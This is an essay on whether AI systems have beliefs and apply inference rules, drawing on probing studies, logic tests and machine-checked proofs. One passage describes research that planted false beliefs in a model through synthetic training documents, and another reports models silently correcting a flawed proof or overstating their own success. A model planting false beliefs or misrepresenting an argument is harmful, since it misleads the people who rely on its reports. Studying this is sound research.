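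A belief must also be capable of being false, which is harder to explain than it looks. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog whose brain enters a certain state when there is a fly in front of it, and occasionally when there is a bee. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. Similarly, a loose electrode might put the monitor into the state that a pulse of 130 normally causes. We want to say that the monitor is then wrong about the pulse, not right about "a pulse of 130 or a loose electrode".

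Naturalistic theories of content try to explain what a state is about in terms of physical causes. They usually appeal to function, so that a state is about what it is supposed to detect. Evolution gave a state in the frog's brain the function of detecting flies by favouring frogs that caught them. Training could do the same for a network, because it strengthens whatever reduces errors. If a state that tracked the pulse survived training because it helped to predict which patients would die, its function is to track the pulse, and it misrepresents the pulse when a loose electrode distorts the signal.

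Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, test language models against five conditions taken from theories of this kind. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selective process such as training. They conclude that language models meet all five conditions, but not that the models have beliefs, because beliefs also involve stable dispositions to act, and the evidence for those, mostly from games, is suggestive but not decisive.

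The monitor's disposition to call a doctor, by contrast, is stable, but the monitor can do little else. A state that could only set off the alarm would be more like a switch than a belief. It would be more like a belief if it also changed how the monitor interpreted the next blood test and what the language model wrote in the note.

### Searle on borrowed content

The philosopher John Searle thought that giving the right answers, however many, would not show that a computer understands them. In a thought experiment he published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching one set of characters with another. His answers could pass for those of a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

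Searle distinguished original content, which a thought about rain has in its own right, from derived content, which a weather map has only because people use it to represent rain. He argued that machines have only derived content, which comes from the conscious people who make and use them, and that only a being capable of consciousness can have original content. On this view, the number in the monitor means "pulse" only because people give it that meaning, as they do with the mark on a thermometer that means "38 degrees".

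The number on the monitor's screen plausibly gets its meaning from the engineers, since they chose what it would stand for. This is less plausible for a state that the network acquired in training. Nobody assigned that state a meaning, and the engineers may have to run experiments to find out what it tracks, so its meaning can hardly come from them.

A follower of Searle could answer that the state then has no meaning at all. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but they are not *about* its age until somebody counts them. A naturalist would reply that the tree does nothing with its rings, whereas the monitor's state guides what the monitor does, and training selected the state for doing so. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough or whether content also requires a conscious subject, and no measurement of the monitor would settle it. If applying an inference rule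 requires original content, a person who sides with Searle has to reject step 2 of the five-step argument. Anyone who accepts the naturalist's reply still needs to find out whether a given system has the right states.

### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a conclusion like Searle's from an argument about language. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning only if somebody uses them with the right intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

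Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention fixed what "bat" meant. A speaker's intention also fixes which of two women a pronoun refers to, and what "tall" means when said of a five-year-old. They then argue that the point holds generally, because sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning are arbitrary and differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada, and only the speaker's intention settles which conventions are in force.

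Several philosophers reply that a model can borrow reference from the people whose text it learned from. You can talk about Aristotle without having met him because your use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. According to Millière and Buckner, the difficulty is that Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Some defenders answer that training a model to reproduce the patterns in human text can replace this intention, and others say that mechanical repetition is enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that someone could repeat a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, but they think we rarely use ambiguous words in this way.

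Another reply is that a word gets its meaning from its inferential connections with other words. This works well for "perpetual motion machine", which has a meaning but refers to nothing, and text contains plenty of evidence about such connections. But it is unclear whether the statistical connections a model learns are the inferential connections that give words their meaning on this theory.

The argument has less bearing on whether a system has beliefs than its conclusion suggests. It concerns public signs, which need intentions behind them because their meanings are conventional. An activation inside a network is not a public sign, and if it has content because of what it tracks and what training selected it for, nobody has to intend anything by it. The second premise also denies that models have certain attitudes, so using the argument to show that they have no beliefs would come close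 to assuming the answer.

One argument for that premise is that models learn from text alone and so have no information about the things words refer to. This objection hardly applies to the monitor, whose readings come from the patient. For language models, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human ratings can select internal states because they contribute to factually accurate answers, and so give those states the function of representing the world.

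### Training a probe

We can test what people believe by offering them bets and seeing which they take. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we cannot pay a language model, and that it might not care about money if we could. But we can record every activation inside it, alter any of them, and run it again from the same starting point, so they recommend examining its internal states to find out whether it has beliefs.

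The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier separate from the network. To look for beliefs with one, an engineer does roughly the following:

1. Feed the network many sentences that are clearly true or clearly false.
2. Record the activations at some layer when the network has reached the last token of each sentence.
3. Train the probe to predict from these activations alone, without the sentence, whether the sentence was true.
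4. Test the probe on sentences it was not trained on.
5. Alter the activations so that the probe's verdict flips, let the network continue, and see whether its output changes to match.

This check worked well on a network that plays the board game Othello. Its makers trained it only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could nevertheless read from its activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activations to flip a square, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it had been using the information, at least to choose legal moves.

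If the engineer stops at step 4, a good score is only weak evidence that the system has beliefs. The network might contain the information without using it. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than truth, because in any practical set of sentences, the true ones will also be the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe.

This happened with an early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. It did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that probes that sorted statements simply into true and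 false worked poorly in new conditions, and seemed to rely on cues that only partly matched truth.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state is belief-like to the extent that it has accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which comes in degrees. Suppose an engineer has trained a probe that seems to read from the monitor's activations whether a patient is bleeding internally.

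*Accuracy* means that the state is usually correct when we would expect the system to know the answer. We attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and beliefs that were mostly false would not explain it. The engineer could test the probe on past patients whose bleeding a surgeon confirmed. But doctors order more blood tests for patients they are worried about, so the probe might only have detected how often the laboratory sent results. She should therefore compare bleeding and non-bleeding patients who had the same number of tests.

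*Coherence* means that the state respects logic and does not depend on how we put the question. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. If the monitor accepts lactate levels in two units, changing the unit should not change the state. The probability of bleeding with a fever should not be higher than the probability of bleeding. We can test coherence even where nobody knows the truth, but it is too weak a test on its own because many things besides belief are coherent. For example, the set of propositions that most Westerners believe might be fairly coherent.

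*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. The evidence for it in language models is mixed at best. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction in the activations separating true from false differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, since a system might track the truth in a piecemeal way that we could not easily read. The monitor deals with only one subject, so the probe would only need to work on both the maternity ward and the surgical ward.

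*Use* means that the system relies on the state to produce its output, as it would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. The engineer could push the monitor's state towards "bleeding" without changing any of the readings. If the monitor uses that state as a belief, its danger estimate should rise and the call should go out. A falling blood pressure should count for more than before, while an unrelated alarm about the patient's oxygen mask should not change. If all the outputs became erratic, she would have shown only that she had damaged the network.

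Use is the criterion that probing studies most often leave untested. It is also the hardest to test in a language model, because the behavior we should expect from a belief depends on what else is going on in the system. A false belief about umbrellas would make an honest adviser give worse advice, but a deceptive adviser might need true beliefs to mislead. The monitor is easier to test because we know fairly well what it ought to do for a patient who is bleeding.

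### How stable the apparent beliefs are

A person who believes that penguins cannot fly will still believe it when the claim is misspelled. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of ten language models. They altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them in the word order used by Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a low score could not be due merely to a probe failing to carry over from the original statements.

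They scored the probes by the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On simple statements in their original form, two kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. So did a third method, which involves prompting the model to say whether the statement is true and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. All three scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, and the third fell most steeply. The scores declined on all four sets of questions, even when they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly.

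Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on familiar wording. But a model may sometimes just fail to work out what a garbled sentence means, as a person can fail to read a sentence that expresses something they believe. This explanation is weaker for the Yoda sentences, which most people can read easily. The study also tested only fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025, with at most 70 billion weights, although the larger Llama models were no more robust than the smaller ones and may have been less so. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found preliminary evidence that more capable models have a consistent direction for truth and weaker ones don't, but it did not test whether the models use that direction.

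Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied other kinds of pressure besides rewording. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. Besides asking the model about the claim directly, they had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Then they told it that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue with it over four turns.

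The result depended on how they had planted the claim. When they put it in the model's instructions, the model used it in its work but often gave it up under challenge, rather like someone who had been playing along. When they instead trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, it applied the claim widely and defended it in argument. Probes also found that the planted claims resembled the model's genuine knowledge. (Another language model did the grading, and Slocum and colleagues left out answers it found ambiguous, so the results may look tidier than the behaviour was.)

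Training worked much less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is unclear whether that model believes the law, because the state it uses for calculation conflicts with the one it uses for criticism. People can be inconsistent in this way too, but the more often a system is, the less we can explain by attributing beliefs to it.

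These findings give the engineer a reason to test the monitor's states in several tasks. If she adds the instruction "patients on this drug have fast pulses" and the monitor stops calling doctors to those patients, it has acted on the claim. She would have better evidence that the monitor believes the claim if it also used the claim to interpret a blood test.

### Representations available for report

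The most detailed recent evidence that a language model uses its internal states as a reasoner uses beliefs comes from the AI company Anthropic, which studied its own Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a way to find what a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the probability of each word, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand passages. This gave them a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary, which tends to make the model produce that word when there is occasion to.

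They then swapped one such direction for another and let the model continue. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", but after they swapped soccer for rugby, it answered "Rugby". These directions typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a concept's representation. Swapping that part still moved the substitute into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

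The model uses the same states to make inferences. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it continued with "8", and the direction for "spider" was active although the word wasn't in the text. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

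A belief should be available for many different purposes, and the researchers tested for this too. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present along these directions.

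A person's belief about which language a passage is in would normally guide both their answers about the passage and how they continue it. In another experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed reports and flexible inferences on nearly every trial but had little effect on continuation. The model had information about the language in more than one form, and it used different forms to report the language and to continue the passage.

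There are two reasons not to call these states beliefs without further tests. One is that the directions stand for single words, while a belief is that something is the case. "Spider" is not a premise. In the question about legs it seems to do the work of "the animal is a spider", but that depends on the rest of the network. The other is that a concept can be active without the model accepting anything. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became active, and nothing suggests that the model believed there was an orange. Inference requires accepting a premise, and thinking of something is not accepting it. (The researchers take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.)

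The experiment with the Spanish passage is relevant to a monitor with a language model attached, because the state that leads the model to write "pulse 130, possible bleeding" in its note might not be the state that sets off the alarm. An engineer who alters a state and sees the note change should also check whether the monitor still calls the doctor.

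## Testing whether it applies modus ponens

A system can have belief-like states for "p" and "if p then q" without ever inferring "q" from them. It can also arrive at "q" in some other way, just as a child who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six can give that answer without multiplying.

To apply modus ponens, a system needs a process that takes a conditional and its antecedent (the "if" part) and produces its consequent (the "then" part). The process must depend on both premises and work whatever the two parts are about. If a system's outputs agree with the rule for some other reason, the system merely conforms to it. Conforming is enough for much of what a hospital wants from a monitor, but step 1 of the five-step argument requires a reasoner to *apply* inference rules.

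### Three systems that take the step

Suppose the hospital had built its monitor as a rule engine, an older kind of program that keeps facts in one list and conditionals in another. (Engineers call the conditionals "rules", which is confusing here, because to a logician they are premises.) The engine would deal with the patient in bed 4 as follows:

1. It adds "bed 4 has a pulse above 130" and "bed 4 has a high lactate level" to its facts as the readings arrive.
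2. It compares the facts with the "if" part of every conditional. One conditional is "if X has a pulse above 130 and X has a high lactate level, then X is in danger", which matches when X is bed 4.
3. It fires that conditional, which means that it adds "bed 4 is in danger" to the facts.
4. It repeats the comparison, because the new fact may match the "if" part of another conditional.

A nurse could type in "if X is in danger, then X needs a doctor", and the engine would use it at once. If she deleted it, the engine would stop drawing conclusions from it. The same matching and firing would work for conditionals about trains. So the engine applies modus ponens. Modus ponens is in what the program does with the two lists, not in either list, so Carroll's regress never starts.

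The hospital's actual monitor is a classifier, a network that sorts patients by their readings. Given the same two readings, it also produces a high estimate of danger, because training built the link between such readings and danger into its weights. This conforms to modus ponens, but the network does not apply the rule. It need not have a separate state for the conditional that it combines with the readings, and no one can give it a new conditional or withdraw an old one without changing its weights.

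Someone could reply that the classifier applies a narrower rule, straight from a fast pulse and a high lactate level to danger. This may well count as an inference rule on the functional definition, as long as the step depends on the content of the readings. The classifier would then be making inferences, but it still could not reason from something a doctor told it that morning.

A language model given "If a patient takes this drug, a fast pulse is harmless" and "The patient in bed 4 takes this drug" can write that a fast pulse is harmless for that patient, even if the drug is new. The rule engine can do the same, but no engineer gave the language model a procedure for matching facts to rules and firing them. Training may have produced such a procedure, or it may have produced a habit of repeating the second half of any "if" sentence or of agreeing with whatever sounds true.

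*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) includes a prompt that describes the engine's procedure in English. It tells the model to list the rules, list the facts, then check each rule against the facts. In its example, "Sam is a bird" follows from "Cats are birds" and "Sam is a cat". Such a prompt may help a model, but it can't create the ability to apply rules, because following the prompt already requires applying general instructions to a particular case. We therefore have to test a language model to find out which kind of process it has.

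### Designing the test

Each test item has some premises and a possible conclusion, and the system has to judge whether the conclusion follows. A good set of items is hard to answer correctly without applying modus ponens.

1. *Use invented words.* "If a patient is dorvic, she is plent. Mrs Hale is dorvic. So Mrs Hale is plent." The system cannot have met this conclusion in its training data.
2. *Include conclusions that contradict common knowledge.* "If something is iron, it floats on water. The anchor is iron. So the anchor floats on water." This is valid, and a system that goes by plausibility will reject it.
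3. *Give every valid item an invalid twin.* The twin uses the same words but affirms the consequent: "Mrs Hale is plent. So Mrs Hale is dorvic." Another useful twin leaves out the conditional altogether, to check that the system needs it.
4. *Vary the wording.* "Dorvic patients are always plent" and "a patient is plent provided that she is dorvic" express the same conditional. The order of the premises should change too.
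5. *Lengthen the chain.* If dorvic patients are plent, plent patients are sarn, and so on, the system has to apply the rule repeatedly. Adding irrelevant conditionals makes it choose which ones to use.

A system that accepts an invalid twin may have reasoned well but taken "if" to mean "if and only if". In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) point out that people usually take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50$" to mean that you'll get the money only if you mow the lawn. On that reading, someone who learns that you got the money can validly conclude that you mowed the lawn. The engineer can rule out this reading by adding a premise such as "some patients are plent for other reasons".

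If the only permitted answers are "true" and "false", a system has no good way to report that Mrs Hale may or may not be dorvic. Asking whether the conclusion *follows* is clearer, because the right answer for the twin is then no.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose an engineer gives two systems 100 modus ponens items and 100 twins that affirm the consequent, with these results (the numbers are invented):

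| System | "Follows" on modus ponens items | "Follows" on invalid twins | Correct answers out of 200 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 70 | 126 | 0.26 |
| B | 90 | 5 | 185 | 0.85 |

System A scores 96 per cent on the modus ponens items and system B scores 90, but a system that answered "follows" to everything would score 100. Discrimination corrects for this by taking the rate of "follows" on the valid items and subtracting the rate on the invalid ones. It is 0.96 − 0.70 = 0.26 for A and 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for B. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error of either figure is at most about 0.05, so B's lead is too large to be due to chance.

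System A seems to respond mainly to word overlap between the premises and the conclusion. System B distinguishes the direction of the conditional. The ten valid items it got wrong are worth checking, because if they all used "provided that", it probably has trouble with the phrase and not with the inference.

Errors accumulate over a chain of inferences. If a system takes each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step chain without error about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). To complete 95 per cent of such chains, it would have to take each step correctly about 99.7 per cent of the time. So a system that fails a third of its 20-step chains may still be applying modus ponens throughout, with occasional slips.

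Real errors are often not independent. A system that checks its work can do better than the calculation predicts, and one that misreads a premise early may get every later step wrong. If accuracy falls much faster than the single-step rate would imply, the system may be having trouble finding the right premise among many, which is the task McCarthy thought his program would need intelligence for.

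### Content effects in earlier models

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Many would accept this one: if an animal is a whale, it lives in the sea; Moby Dick lives in the sea; so Moby Dick is a whale. The conclusion is true in the novel, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that a herring is a whale. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on judgements of logic a content effect.

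Earlier language models showed it too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) recounts several studies. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues found the effect in syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises about all, some or none of a class. They also found it in the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a conditional such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". When Bertolazzi and colleagues offered models a choice of conclusions, the models favoured the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises. A 2025 study by Balappanawar and colleagues extended the finding to various rules of propositional logic, the part of logic that includes modus ponens. According to *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*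 (2025), performance dropped sharply when arguments contradicted common sense.

If a system only applied modus ponens, the subject of the argument would make no difference. A content effect therefore shows that something besides the rule influences the answer, but it does not show that the rule has no influence. People show content effects too, and nobody concludes that they never reason. A network may contain both a process that applies the rule and one that responds to the subject. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites evidence that a language model contains a reasoning circuit, a group of components that work together on one task, and that other components carrying beliefs about the world can contaminate this circuit.

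*FregeLogic* was an entry in a competition that measured content effects directly. The organisers used 960 syllogisms in four balanced groups, one for each combination of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. They divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE, the content effect, measures how far believability swayed its judgements. A content effect of zero leaves the accuracy unchanged, and a content effect of 5 divides it by about 2.8. This penalty suits anyone who wants to know whether a system judges by logical form, though an engineer who only wanted a reliable product might find it harsh.

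Some of these models also accepted invalid arguments that resemble modus ponens. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of denying the antecedent, the invalid step from "if p then q" and "not p" to "not q". The argument is: if you want to drive a car, you must have a driver's licence; you do not want to drive a car; so you need not have a licence. GPT-4o correctly called this invalid, but two Llama models, including one with 70 billion weights, called it valid, perhaps because the conclusion sounds sensible. The example comes from a collection of errors, so it doesn't show how often the models made this mistake.

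### Newer models and ordinary conditionals

Reasoning models now make few mistakes with modus ponens itself. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models and three models without reasoning training. Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the candidate problems, and experts in logic chose 20 for each of ten patterns of inference. The reasoning models were nearly perfect on modus ponens and on modus tollens, the valid step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". They also did well at rejecting plainly bad arguments, such as "It is raining, therefore it is raining and it is cold".

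Problems on which textbook logic and common sense disagree were more revealing. In classical logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people find this absurd, but the reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time, which Ozeki and colleagues call a formalist bias. The bias weakened when the models were told to answer as people ordinarily would, but two of the four reasoning models still gave formal and everyday answers about equally often.

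Ozeki and colleagues present this as a shortcoming, and for a conversational assistant it may be one. But it is rather favourable evidence that the models apply the rule, because a system that went by plausibility would have rejected the blue car. However, the models could have memorised this pattern from logic textbooks, and the problems do not rule out recall because they used ordinary words rather than invented ones. The set also contained no items affirming the consequent, which are harder to reject than "It is raining, therefore it is raining and it is cold", where the conclusion obviously adds something. We therefore know that these models would match system A on the valid items, but not whether they would match system B on the harder twins.

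Morosi and colleagues compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one problem, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and he has not mowed it. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got €50. Logically, the answer doesn't follow either way, but people tend to say no. Some models always used the logical meaning of "if" and missed what Mary implied. Others applied one interpretation to every conditional, including ones like "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Models built for reasoning were no better than the rest at matching people's interpretations.

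This counts against the claim that models reason as people do. But Step 2 requires only that they apply inference rules, and a model that sticks to the logical meaning of "if" can do that. The hospital should still care about the difference, because a doctor who writes "if the pulse passes 130, call me" probably doesn't want a call about a pulse of 90.

On this evidence, current reasoning models probably apply modus ponens in short arguments, in the sense that the process works for new content and depends on the premises. An engineer with access to a model's activations can get better evidence by altering one premise in them, as in the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant".

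### Long chains and the Apple puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-discussed study by researchers at Apple, tested models on longer problems. It compared reasoning models with similar models that do not write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on puzzles whose size could be adjusted. In one puzzle, the solver has to move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

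The calculation about chains would lead us to expect a fall to zero even if the title is wrong to suggest that the models were not really thinking. Moving ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, so a solver who made each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete the puzzle only about 36 per cent of the time. Fifteen discs take at least 32,767 moves, and the same solver would almost never succeed. The collapse is therefore good evidence that the models could not reliably carry out very long procedures, but weak evidence that they were not applying rules on the way.

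*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to how the researchers scored the puzzles. Some complete solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and some of the puzzles had no solution, so a model could fail without having reasoned badly. The comment adds that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution may come from repeating an easy step. It concludes that the question is "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". (Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, but the objections about solvability and length are ones that anybody can check.)

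These objections remove much of the support for a fundamental limit, but they do not show that the models would have solved the largest solvable puzzles with more room. The study is also a poor guide to what systems can do now, because the models it tested date from early 2025 and AI systems have since produced arguments far longer than any of the solutions in Apple's study.

### What a machine-checked proof shows

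Many of these arguments are mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In Lean, a proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Applying that function to a proof of p is modus ponens. If someone affirms the consequent by giving the function a proof of q instead, the types do not match and Lean rejects the line. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

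AI systems became very good at writing such proofs in 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports the AI company Mistral's claim that its free model solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. He found the proof with Claude, and said it "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers.

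When the kernel accepts a proof, we can be almost certain that the theorem at the top of the file follows from the axioms, but it may not be the theorem people wanted. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open conjectures in geometry that it had chosen itself. It solved 9 of the 87 that were properly stated and still open, with Lean proofs for all nine. Khaitan and colleagues excluded two further answers because they relied on gaps in the wording. One of these solved the problem as written but not the intended one, because the statement allowed a certain quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial.

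Some of the nine proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express. Lean has checked that the conjectures in those proofs follow from these facts, but a mathematician still has to establish the facts. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean's library.

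Human reviewers can misjudge a formal statement too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 54 statements written by recent models. Lean could process all of them, but they had not passed as faithful to the originals. Lean then proved four equivalent to versions that reviewers had accepted.

#### The written argument and the checked one

A Lean proof may differ from the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When they asked the model to put this proof into Lean, it produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might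 have thought the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five. They claim only that the Lean code fails to show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So a checked proof does not show that the prose beside it is correct, and separate tests are needed to tell whether any written steps are the ones that led a model to its answer.

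#### The system that wrote the proof

A program could type random characters and keep only what the Lean kernel accepts. Everything it kept would be valid, even though the part that did the typing could not reason. But it would never produce 17 million lines, because valid proofs are far too rare among random strings. A model that finds long proofs must therefore propose valid steps much more often than chance would. It must also use lemmas that it stated only shortly before and cannot have memorised, so the proofs test modus ponens on new content, much as invented words do.

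A finished proof doesn't show the model's failures. Relying on it alone is like reporting that system A got 96 modus ponens items right without mentioning the 70 invalid twins it accepted. To judge the model apart from the checker, we would want to know how many invalid steps it proposed and whether it detected them before the kernel rejected them. Khaitan and colleagues provide some evidence about this. The model's estimates of its chance of solving each of the 87 problems averaged about 62 per cent, but it solved only about 10 per cent of them, and it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

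*722 теоремы от ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematical results in October, many with Lean proofs, along with statistics on the number of attempts and ten transcripts of the model's reasoning. Ten transcripts are few for 722 results, but a reader can at least check them for steps that the model proposed and then withdrew.

The answer also depends on what we count as part of the system. Lean's kernel is a rule-bound program that applies modus ponens perfectly, so a language model combined with the kernel applies the rule even if the model only makes good guesses. The hospital could similarly have a rule engine check each inference in the language model's note before the monitor acts on the note. The combined monitor would apply modus ponens to the premises it was given, including the false ones.

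## Testing whether it revises its conclusions on new evidence

A theorem that Lean has checked stays proved no matter how many premises someone adds later, and so does any conclusion that follows by modus ponens. But new evidence can undermine a conclusion about a patient. A fast pulse may be good evidence of bleeding until a nurse mentions that the patient has just climbed the stairs. A system could therefore apply modus ponens perfectly and still fail the next requirement in step 1, which is to revise its conclusions when new evidence bears on them.

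### Three things called revision

When people say that a machine "changed its mind", they may mean that training changed its weights, that it gave a different answer later in the same conversation, or that someone or something changed a record it relies on. In each case we can ask whether the system itself made the change or somebody else did.

Suppose the monitor keeps missing bleeding in patients whose medicine holds their pulse down, and the engineers retrain it on more of these patients. Its estimates then change because of evidence, but the monitor did not weigh that evidence. The engineers revised it by choosing the records and running a training procedure, separate from the finished monitor, that adjusted its weights. The answer would be less clear for a system that ran its own training on the ward and picked which cases to learn from.

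Changing weights can also have effects that ordinary revision does not. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on one fact after another. Some earlier facts disappeared completely from the model's answers. But when those facts had been taught by repeated statements, sentences expressing them kept about 69 per cent of the increase in probability that training had given them. When the model failed, 68.8 per cent of its answers gave the newest fact instead. Questions about the old facts no longer led the model to state them, though it had not rejected them.

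A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. The model produces each answer from the text so far, including its earlier answers and any new evidence, so if the evidence changes the answer, the model's own processing made the change. This is the best candidate for revision by the system itself. But the text also includes any annoyance the user expresses, and that might change the answer too.

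When a system uses a stored record, whether it has revised a conclusion depends on who changes the record. If a nurse corrects the patient's file and the monitor's next estimate differs, the monitor has drawn a new conclusion from a record the nurse revised. If the monitor deletes "in danger" from the file because the readings that supported it have changed, the monitor made the revision.

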